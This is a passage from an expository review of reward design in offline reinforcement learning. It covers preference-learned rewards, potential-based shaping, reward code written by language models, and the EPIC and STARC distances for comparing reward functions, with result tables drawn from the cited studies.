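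The effect of smoothness is the hardest to isolate. If smoothness helps, a less exact copy of the reward could train a better agent, and some results suggest this. On maze2d-medium, Shin and colleagues' information-gain networks ranked 82.4 per cent of unseen pairs correctly after ten rounds, against 78.3 per cent for the disagreement networks, but the disagreement networks produced the better agent. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of fitting the reward and found that the resulting policies were similar, even though some methods predicted the labels better than others. These results could equally mean that the agents are insensitive to small errors in the reward.

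### Behaviours that no benchmark reward describes

Preferences are more clearly useful when there is no benchmark reward to copy. Shin and colleagues used D4RL's open maze, where the recorded data only show a ball travelling between random points. One of them labelled comparisons in favour of circling the maze anticlockwise, and the trained agent circled continuously, although no recorded segment contains a full circuit. Other sets of labels taught agents to trace a "2" or a "Z", or to stay near the top of the maze. In the medium maze, 25 comparisons were enough to teach an agent to take a longer route to the goal to avoid a forbidden region.

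They also recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour in CartPole, a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, and let the pole swing all the way round. Here they could count the desired behaviour directly, without using any reward. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, in which the cart stayed in view and the pole did what the labels favoured.

| Behaviour | Random data | Trained agent |
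|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

In a pilot study, six participants each labelled 100 random pairs to teach a goal location in the medium maze. Training on 15 comparisons chosen by disagreement from the pooled labels gave a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the benchmark reward. On the scale of the earlier table, that is a score of 86.6, almost the same as the 86.4 from simulated labels. Training on 15 random comparisons gave about the same return (122.5), which Shin and colleagues attribute to the small pool of labelled pairs. All six participants also taught an agent to circle the open maze.

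### What a person's choice can add

A person comparing two short segments of behaviour may use knowledge that the segments' returns leave out. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, but most people would prefer the steps towards it. They argue that people judge by *regret*, which is how much worse a segment is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

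If people do judge this way, the Bradley-Terry fit approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. In each state, the optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. It also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward identifies the best action. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward.

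This means human labels can improve on a benchmark reward in a way that simulated labels cannot. However, Knox and colleagues used simulated choices based on regret, so their experiments show what follows if people judge by regret, but not that people did so on D4RL. The undetermined constant also remains a danger, because in their tests it sometimes led agents to seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason.

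### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) changed the reward model to account for how people watch a recording. The reward at each step can depend on everything earlier in the segment, and some moments count for more than others. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the segment in order and outputs a reward for each step. A further layer uses the whole segment to assign each step a weight, and the weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. For relabelling, Kim and colleagues use only the unweighted rewards.

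They labelled the 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves and trained IQL in eight runs. The "single-step" column gives results for a standard network, fitted to the same labels, that scores each state-action pair separately.

| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Single-step | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 73.9 | 31.1 | 70.1 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 68.1 | 19.4 | 65.3 |
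| antmaze-large-play | 48.8 | 24.3 | 42.4 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 44.4 | 5.9 | 19.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 73.6 | 57.8 | 69.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.1 |

Preference Transformer nearly matched the benchmark reward on locomotion but did worse in all four mazes, by the most in large-diverse. In the recordings Kim and colleagues show, the learned reward rises as the ant approaches the goal and falls when the ant flips over. The benchmark reward lacks this dense guidance, but the learned reward still did not produce a higher success rate.

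People's choices often differed from simulated ones. In AntMaze, two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same benchmark return, but a person can see which ant is heading the right way. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated labels can give misleading results.

History matters most for behaviour that a single state cannot describe. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a hopper to do two backflips in one jump. The single-step reward failed at this task, presumably because the hopper's state does not record how many times it has rotated.

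### Human labels against benchmark rewards

Yuan and colleagues provide the broadest test of human labels. They paid about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare segments, after showing them five worked examples per task. They discarded the labels of people who did badly on a small set of expert-labelled pairs. The table gives averages calculated from their dataset scores, each of which used three seeds. Both learned rewards use a transformer like the one used by Kim and colleagues.

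| Tasks | Algorithm | Benchmark reward | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | IQL | 81.6 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| | TD3+BC | 76.1 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | IQL | 57.2 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| | CQL | 50.7 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| | TD3+BC | 19.3 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Adroit (9) | IQL | 59.4 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| | CQL | 2.1 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
| | TD3+BC | 14.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

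Human labels beat the benchmark reward in only two of the nine rows. One is CQL on Adroit, where the benchmark-reward runs failed on the expert data. The other is TD3+BC on AntMaze, where the whole gain comes from the two umaze datasets and the agent still almost never succeeds in the larger mazes. The benchmark-reward scores for the three walker datasets are identical to the second decimal place under IQL and TD3+BC, probably because of a copying error, so the TD3+BC locomotion average in the benchmark column is uncertain.

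Individual datasets vary much more. On hopper-medium, TD3+BC scored 99.4 with human labels and 60.4 with the benchmark reward. But agents trained on random rewards can also do well on that dataset, so the score is weak evidence about the labels' quality. On hopper-medium-replay, where the reward matters, human labels cut IQL's score from 97.4 to 22.7. With the single-step reward fitted to the same labels, IQL scored 87.1. That reward also matched the transformer on AntMaze under IQL, with an average of 55.9, so the large advantage Kim and colleagues found for their model does not hold everywhere.

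Newer reward models have closed most of the gap on locomotion. In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data. Their best version learns to denoise state-action pairs under two conditions, "preferred" and "not preferred", and gives a pair a higher reward if denoising works better under "preferred". With Yuan and colleagues' human labels and five seeds, it averaged 79.3 on the nine locomotion datasets with IQL and 81.1 with TD3+BC. It reached 82.5 with DTR, an algorithm designed for learned preference rewards. Yuan and colleagues' comparable figure for IQL with the benchmark reward is 81.6.

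Pang and colleagues found that their rewards outperformed the benchmark reward on some hopper datasets, and suggest that the benchmark reward may not support offline learning well enough. A simpler explanation may be that their formula always gives a positive number, so it encourages the hopper to stay upright whatever the labels were. Their test of label quantity supports this on hopper-medium, where IQL scored 74.7 with two labelled pairs and 71.0 with 2,000. But the labels clearly mattered on hopper-medium-replay, where the score rose from 32.8 to 86.1.

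Whether a learned reward outperforms the benchmark reward can also depend on which baseline scores are used. On the six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, Pang and colleagues report an average of 86.5 for IQL with their learned reward and 86.7 for FTB, which uses preferences to generate better trajectories and then imitates them. IQL with the benchmark reward averages 83.4 on these datasets in the scores that Luo and colleagues compared with OTR's, which is lower than both results, but 89.7 in Yuan and colleagues' runs, which is higher than both.

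Pang and colleagues' best Adroit result is on pen-human, where IQL scored 88.3 with their learned reward, compared with 78.5 with the benchmark reward in Yuan and colleagues' runs. On pen-cloned, IQL scored lower with the learned reward (70.4) than with the benchmark reward (83.4). On the *human* and *cloned* data for door and hammer, IQL with the learned reward scored below 7, so a better reward model did not make up for the shortage of useful data.

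Human labels helped most clearly outside these three families, in a driving simulator whose handwritten reward combines eight factors. Yuan and colleagues measured success rates there, so the scoring did not favour the handwritten reward. With IQL, human labels raised the success rate for left turns from 53 to 70 per cent, but lowered it from 71 to 62 per cent for cruising and from 85 to 80 per cent when other cars cut in. The average was almost unchanged.

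Most of this evidence comes from a few sets of labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reuses Kim and colleagues' labels for locomotion and the Adroit pen, and reports that the labellers were experts with specific criteria. Such labels partly reflect the same idea of the task as the benchmark reward. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests a new reward model on existing crowdsourced labels for six locomotion and two AntMaze datasets. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels for only one of its locomotion datasets, hopper-medium-replay, and generates the rest from the benchmark reward.

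## Rewards rewritten by people and by language models

Researchers can also write a new reward formula by hand, or have a language model write one. The new formula may give the agent earlier feedback on the same goal, or it may change the goal, intentionally or not. For one family of changes, a theorem guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the theorem in 1999. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates it in a survey of rewards that change during training. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. The agent then trains on

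shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. Moving to a state with a much higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs points.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra terms over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

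γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The other term is zero if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can terminate. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as long as the potential is bounded. In both cases, shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Conversely, the theorem establishes that only this form of bonus is harmless whatever the task's rewards and dynamics are, although other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task.

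The condition on terminal states is easy to break. Subtracting 1 from every AntMaze reward, for example, breaks it because the subtraction is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 100 everywhere, including at the goal. This is safe only because the ant cannot end the episode by failing. States where an episode reaches its time limit need no special potential if the training code does not treat them as terminal.

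### A five-cell corridor

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of five cells and can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, where the episode ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potentials of cells 1 to 4 be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cell 5 has a potential of 0 because it is terminal.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
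| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 | 0.225 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.75 | 0.250 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 | −0.250 |

The direct walk has a shaped return of 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.175 + 0.729 × 0.25 = 0.729. Its original return is also 0.729, because Φ is zero in the starting cell. An agent that steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and back gains 0.225 and then loses 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so it gains nothing by moving back and forth.

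A simpler bonus would add 0.5 for every step to the right and subtract nothing for a step to the left. An agent that moved back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever would then get a return of 2.63, more than the 2.45 from the direct walk. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress, and the agent rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly, according to Bahrpeyma.

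Breaking the terminal condition can do similar damage. If a pit to the left of cell 1 ended the episode with no reward, and the designer gave it a potential of 1, stepping into it would earn 0.9 at once, more than the 0.729 for walking to the goal.

### Which changes keep the task

The following table applies the same reasoning to other changes.

| Change to the reward | Does the best policy stay the same? |
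|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Yes |
| Add a constant at every step | Yes, if the agent cannot affect the episode's length |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes, if Φ is zero in terminal states |
| Pay for progress without charging for retreat | No guarantee |
| Change the weights on speed, survival and effort | No guarantee |
| Add a new term, such as one for posture | No guarantee |

A change to the reward without a guarantee may still be an improvement, particularly if the original reward described the task badly, but showing this requires a separate task metric.

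### What shaping can do with fixed data

Shaping can lead an online agent to places it would otherwise take a long time to find, but no reward can add a missing transition to a fixed offline dataset. If no recorded ant walked through a certain passage, the agent will not learn how to reach the far end from a high potential there.

Shaping can still reduce the number of steps over which credit must propagate. With the corridor's original reward, one round of Q-learning updates raises only the value of stepping from cell 4 to the goal, and the increase takes three more rounds to reach cell 1. With the shaped reward, stepping right has a higher value than stepping left in every cell after the first round. The ideal potential for each state is its best achievable value, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 4. With this potential, the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage, which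 is zero for every correct step and negative for every mistake.

Shaping lowers the true value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). This amount cancels out in CQL's pessimism penalty, which compares the values of different actions in the same state. It also cancels out in IQL, which weights each recorded action by how far its value exceeds the state's value. If these algorithms stored exact values in a table and trained for long enough, shaping would not change the policies they learned.

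Real agents use neural networks, so their starting estimates matter, as they did when Sun and colleagues added constants to rewards. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping is equivalent to starting each estimate at Φ(s) instead of zero. A potential above the true value therefore acts like a negative constant added to rewards and makes the agent optimistic about unrecorded actions, while a low potential makes it pessimistic. This may partly explain why adding a constant to the potential improved a deep learning agent's results in a 2025 experiment that Bahrpeyma cites, although the theory treats such a constant as irrelevant.

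Shaping with a positive potential can make the true values of good actions negative, so methods with a fixed lower limit on values, such as the zero that PARS uses in AntMaze, have to adjust that limit.

There is little direct evidence on offline shaping. Bahrpeyma's survey names only one method that modifies the rewards in a fixed dataset, and that method fills in missing rewards. Bahrpeyma describes repeatedly revising such rewards as a possible extension, not an established family of methods, and warns that a higher shaped return may reflect errors in the reward model, which the agent cannot expose without new interaction. Bahrpeyma therefore recommends that researchers report performance under the original task criterion, separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm's constraints, and vary data coverage.

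### STO-RL: subgoals ordered by a language model

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, tested shaping on fixed datasets and measured success directly. They gave a language model, ChatGPT 5.0, a description of each task, including a map of the maze where there was one. The model returned an ordered list of subgoals and a function that assigns every state to a stage k, from 1 to K. At step t of an episode with a limit of T steps, the potential is

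Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

Halfway through an episode, the potential is −0.5 in stage 1 and −0.25 in stage 2, so moving from stage 1 to stage 2 adds about 0.25 to the reward. Staying in the same stage lowers the reward slightly at every step, as long as γ is above (T − 1)/T. Gu and colleagues relabelled each dataset with the shaped reward and trained IQL on it.

Two of the four tasks are small grid worlds, CliffWalking and FourRoom. The other two are PointMaze tasks, in which a ball rolls through one of D4RL's mazes and earns a single point at the goal. Gu and colleagues generated their own data, 1,000 trajectories per task. They compared STO-RL with ordinary IQL, HIQL (a hierarchical version of IQL that sets its own subgoals), and GC-BC, a form of behaviour cloning given the same subgoals as STO-RL.

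In the grid worlds, all four methods found the shortest path and succeeded every time, though STO-RL needed fewer training iterations. This is what the cancellation argument predicts for small problems that an algorithm can solve almost exactly. The mazes separated the methods, as the success rates over 100 trials show:

| | PointMaze-UMaze | PointMaze-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 49% | 51% |
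| IQL, original reward | 24% | 17% |
| GC-BC | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

The comparison with IQL is the most informative because only the reward differs, while the data and algorithm stay the same. Shaping raised the success rate by 44 percentage points in the small maze and 38 in the medium one. GC-BC's success rate in the medium maze was 3 points higher than STO-RL's, but this difference is within the noise because each rate has a standard error of about 5 points. STO-RL's episodes there were also shorter on average (381 steps against 407).

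The small maze has a time limit of 200 steps, and STO-RL's episodes lasted 195 on average. If failures count as 200 steps, its successful episodes averaged about 193, so a slightly slower ball would often have failed. Some of the gain in success may therefore come from reaching the goal faster.

Gu and colleagues repeated the medium-maze experiment with subgoals from three other language models. Some of the models placed subgoals in dead ends, but the order was mostly right and STO-RL still did well. Gu and colleagues did not test a potential built without a language model. A standard shortest-path search over the same map could also have ordered the cells, so the experiments support the shaping more than the use of a language model.

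They also say the shaping preserves the best policy, but the formula does not guarantee this. The potential is not zero when an episode ends, so the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) differs between policies. For example, with the small maze's settings, five stages, and the time limit counted as an ending, a policy that reaches the goal after 150 steps in half its episodes and otherwise never leaves stage 1 has a shaped return of about 0.01. A policy that succeeds equally fast in only 40 per cent of episodes but otherwise gets stuck in stage 4 has a higher shaped return, 0.12. The potential also depends on elapsed time, which the ball's state of two positions and two velocities does not include. The measured success rates are still good evidence that the reward is useful, but they do not show that it preserves the best policy.

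### Safe but unhelpful potentials

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that an agent will find it sooner. For example, a potential estimated from recorded data can steer an agent toward worse states if the recorded behaviour depended on a variable missing from the data.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, illustrate this with a robot that takes large or small steps. Which step will steady it depends on a condition that the demonstrator can see but the learner cannot. For the learner, the best achievable value is 5.0 when unsteady and 5.5 when steady, so a correct potential would reward regaining balance with half a point. Standard estimates from a skilled demonstrator's data are 10 for both states, which gives no guidance. Estimates from a poor demonstrator's data are −23 when unsteady and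 −42 when steady, so the shaping would penalize the robot by 19 points for steadying itself. Li and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on each state's value that allows for the hidden condition, and use it as the potential for an agent that then learns online.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025), a large online comparison, is even less favourable to shaping. It used 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of them for a pair of hands. Each task has a simple reward, for distance moved or a goal reached, and a dense "heuristic" reward that the benchmark's designers added to make learning easier. All agents trained online, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as the underlying algorithm. The scores below measure only the simple task reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the heuristic reward scores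 1. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the runs.

| Training reward or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum of task and heuristic rewards | 0.84 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

Potential-based shaping, the only method in the table designed to preserve the best policy under the task reward, performed worst. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward as the potential, so the agent earned extra reward only when the heuristic reward rose. A potential should estimate future success, which a good per-step reward does not necessarily do. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this potential than against shaping in general.

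### HEPO: a heuristic reward with a check on the task

HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation), Lee and colleagues' own method, does not try to preserve the best policy. It trains two policies at once. The first maximises only the heuristic reward, while the second solves

maximise J + H, subject to J being at least as high as the first policy's

where J is the return from the task reward and H the return from the heuristic reward. In practice, the second policy trains on (1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward. The weight α rises while this policy does worse than the first on the task and falls once it does better. HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating the policy trained on the heuristic reward alone, averaged over the tasks.

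Lee and colleagues also asked 12 graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Each student trained a policy, watched the videos, revised the reward and repeated. With ordinary PPO, five of the 12 final rewards scored about 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1 for the benchmark's carefully engineered reward. Four others scored zero. Two of those gave the distance term the wrong sign, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

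HEPO raised the average from 0.44 to 0.94. For example, it scored 1.68 to PPO's 0.30 with a reward that gave one penalty a weight of 1 instead of the benchmark's 7.5. It still failed with the two rewards that had the wrong sign.

An offline version of HEPO would be harder to build because HEPO compares the two policies' task returns on fresh episodes. An offline agent would have to estimate those returns from old data, which is unreliable.

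### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The paper examines the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

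Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the task metric. They then changed the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across pairs of four different algorithms, using 107 functions written by experts, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise probably lowered these figures, since each function had only ten agents per setting, but some differences were real. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on one function that worked well with γ = 0.8 earned less than a quarter as much with γ = 0.99.

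In the second part of the study, 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. All of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97 per cent of the participants wrote a denser reward.

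Fifty-three per cent of the final rewards described the task wrongly in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at every step, whereas a trip to the food risks becoming thirsty far from the water. The hopper that stands still to collect its survival bonus exploits the same weakness. Most participants (83 per cent) judged states one at a time, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

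Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. These 22 had each tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts. The study counted a reward as overfitted if the same expert had discarded a reward that beat it by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. The margin was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or only four steps per episode. The test also left out the expert's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen a worse reward. The figure is stronger evidence that hand-tuned rewards transfer poorly to other algorithms than that experts fitted them closely to one.

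D4RL's locomotion and Adroit rewards date from the 2010s, when researchers used them to train online agents. If their designers adjusted the weights until the algorithms of the time learned well, those weights may not suit a pessimistic algorithm on fixed data. They may also favour newer algorithms that resemble the old ones. Booth and colleagues tested neither these rewards nor any offline algorithm, so this is only a suspicion. The survival bonus, however, is a known case of a mismatch. Mania, Guy and Recht removed it for training but kept it for evaluation.

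Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn. For D4RL, researchers could then tune the training reward for each algorithm, as they do other settings, as long as they rank the agents by a fixed task metric.

### Changing the hopper's weights during training

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, compared the hopper's default reward with one whose weights adapt as the agent learns. The experiment was online and used PPO, with more than 20 training runs per condition. Their method, ROGER, keeps the forward speed and survival bonus as the main reward and adds penalties for torque and for tilting the torso. Each penalty has a threshold, set at the maximum torque of 1 and a tilt of about 10 degrees. The weight on the main reward is roughly

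1 − (torque/1)² − (tilt/10°)²

with a minimum of zero, and the penalties share the rest. At a torque of 0.33 and a tilt of 2 degrees, the main reward has a weight of about 0.85. If either quantity reaches its threshold, the agent trains only on the penalties. The actual rule also makes an allowance for uncertainty in the measurements.

The adapted hoppers travelled 6.6 metres, 20 per cent farther than those trained on the default reward, while using 57 per cent less torque and tilting 59 per cent less. Both reductions are unsurprising, because the default reward barely penalises torque and does not directly penalise tilt. Each penalty used alone reduced the quantity it targeted and left the other near its default level. The increase in distance is more interesting, since the main reward had a lower weight. But these hoppers covered far less ground than D4RL's reference expert (an estimated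 17.9 metres), and the advantage might not last with more training. ROGER also did not prevent falls.

This reward changes the task because it depends on upright posture and gentle control as well as speed. Distance, torque and tilt are therefore better measures of its effect than the default return. A researcher could test a fixed version offline, because D4RL's recorded actions and torso angles are enough to compute both penalties. The adaptation would be harder to reproduce offline, since it requires observing how each new policy behaves.

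### Reward code from language models

Eureka (2023) established a common method for having a language model write the whole reward function. The model reads the environment's source code, with the reward function removed, and writes candidate rewards as programs. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate, measures how well the policy does the task, and returns the results to the model, which revises its code. Text2Reward, from about the same time, also uses feedback to refine reward code and has trained a simulated hopper to do a backflip.

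Eureka's rewards, which are known for outperforming human-written ones, had mixed results in a later comparison on the standard MuJoCo robots. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, trained agents online with Eureka's rewards and with the official ones. With Eureka's rewards, the hopper travelled 1 per cent less distance, the half-cheetah 2 per cent more and the walker 18 per cent less. The paper reports distance divided by the volume of the robot's body, but Eureka does not change the body, so the percentage differences are the same for distance alone.

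Its largest lead was 78 per cent, on the four-legged ant. This figure is doubtful because the reported distance and score imply an ant less than half the size of the one in the paper's three other ant tasks. RoboMoRe itself has the language model redesign both the robot's body and the reward, so its much higher scores are weak evidence about the rewards alone.

Code generated this way is not guaranteed to preserve the task. Bahrpeyma lists likely faults, including badly scaled terms, loops that accumulate reward and unintended incentives to end the episode, and suggests checking for them automatically. A more cautious approach, used in STO-RL, is to let the model supply only a potential. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between trajectories and keep updating it during training. They argue that this does not affect the best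 policy, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this from the published description. If the method updates only the Φ(s′) part of a stored reward and leaves an old Φ(s) in place, the terms no longer cancel.

Relabelling a fixed dataset with generated rewards would take little compute, but choosing between the candidate reward functions would be difficult. Eureka chooses by running the policy trained on each candidate in a simulator and scoring it on the task, which can't be done with a fixed dataset alone.

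## How to measure whether a benchmark reward is misspecified

Researchers usually compare training rewards by the normalised score, which they compute from the benchmark reward. This makes it hard to discover that the benchmark reward is misspecified, meaning that it favours something other than what its designer wants. To check for this, they can score agents by a measure other than that reward, compare reward formulas directly, ask people to judge behaviour, or train agents to get as much of the reward as possible.

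### What a higher benchmark score establishes

Suppose the designer of a hopper task wants the robot to travel as far as possible in eight seconds. A researcher trains one agent on the benchmark reward and another on a substitute, then scores both by benchmark return and by distance. These numbers are invented, but they fit the hopper's return formula:

| Training reward | Benchmark return | Distance |
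|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1,500 | 8 m |
| Substitute | 1,625 | 5 m |

The first hopper runs at 2 metres per second and falls after 500 steps. The second moves slowly and stays upright for all 1,000.

Most papers on substitute rewards report only the return column. In that column, the agent trained on the substitute reward scores 125 points higher, so the benchmark reward was the weaker training signal, at least for this algorithm and dataset. The researcher scored both agents with the benchmark reward, so their returns can't show how well that reward measures task success.

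As the bottom-right cell shows, the second hopper travelled 3 metres less than the first but earned a higher return, so the return ranks the two agents wrongly. If the cell held 9 metres instead, the two columns would rank the agents the same way, and the benchmark reward would pass this one test. The Adroit door reward fails this kind of test in principle, because a hand that never fully opens the door can outscore one that always opens it fully but late.

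A reversal like this is evidence of a misspecified reward only if it is larger than the noise and the task metric is right. If every fall damaged the robot, the designer might prefer the slower hopper, and distance alone would be the wrong metric. Researchers should therefore choose the metric before they see the results.

### EPIC: comparing reward formulas without training

Training an agent is a slow and ambiguous way to compare two rewards. Poor performance may be due to the reward or the algorithm, and even when the agent does well, the rewards may differ in situations it never met. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a direct comparison called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It evaluates both rewards on a sample of transitions and measures how much they differ, after removing differences that do not affect the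 best policy.

The first step removes potential-based shaping. Leaving out actions for simplicity, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, s′) with

R(s, s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (overall average)

The averages are over randomly drawn next states. Raising a state's potential by one point lowers the reward of every move out of it by one point. It also lowers the average reward from that state by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The γ term cancels the change in reward for moves into the state.

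The second step removes differences in scale. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for opposite rewards.

For example, suppose an agent can stay in a left or right room or move between them, with γ = 0.5. The *position* reward is 1 for every step that ends in the right room. The *shaped* reward doubles the position reward and adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 4 in the right room and 0 in the left. The *crossing* reward is 1 for each move from left to right.

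| Move | Position | Shaped | Crossing | Position, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted | Crossing, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.375 |
| left to right | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| right to left | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.125 |
| right to right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward for moving right, for instance, becomes 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1. After adjustment, the shaped reward is exactly twice the position reward, so the distance between them is 0, although the original columns look different. The crossing reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the position reward and a distance of 0.53. EPIC correctly separates these two because the position reward favours staying in the right room, while the crossing reward favours going back and forth.

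### STARC: a distance tied to the ranking of policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One member of the family adjusts the reward with a value function V, which can belong to any fixed policy:

adjusted reward = average over the next state s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

It then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two results. In the two-room example, using the value function of a random policy gives the same adjusted rewards as EPIC. The distance between the position and crossing rewards is 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, exactly twice the EPIC distance.

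EPIC and STARC differ when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent slips half the time it takes a particular step. A reward of 2 given only when it slips has the same average as a reward of 1 given every time it takes the step, so every policy earns the same expected return under both. STARC averages over the outcomes and gives a distance of 0, but EPIC can give a distance above 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards being compared rank all policies the same way. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much of the first reward a researcher can lose by using the second to choose between policies. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

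Estimates are noisier on simulated robots. In Reacher, a MuJoCo task with a two-jointed arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the usual reward and a shaped copy, although the true distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates correctly rank the shaped copy as closer to the usual reward, but an estimate of 0.90 alone doesn't prove that two rewards differ.

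### What the dataset leaves out

Both distances depend on which transitions the researcher samples. Suppose a dataset from the two-room task contains only the two moves that start in the left room. On those moves, the adjusted crossing reward is exactly three-quarters of the adjusted position reward, so the EPIC distance is 0. But the best action in the right room differs between the two rewards, and the dataset has no moves that start there.

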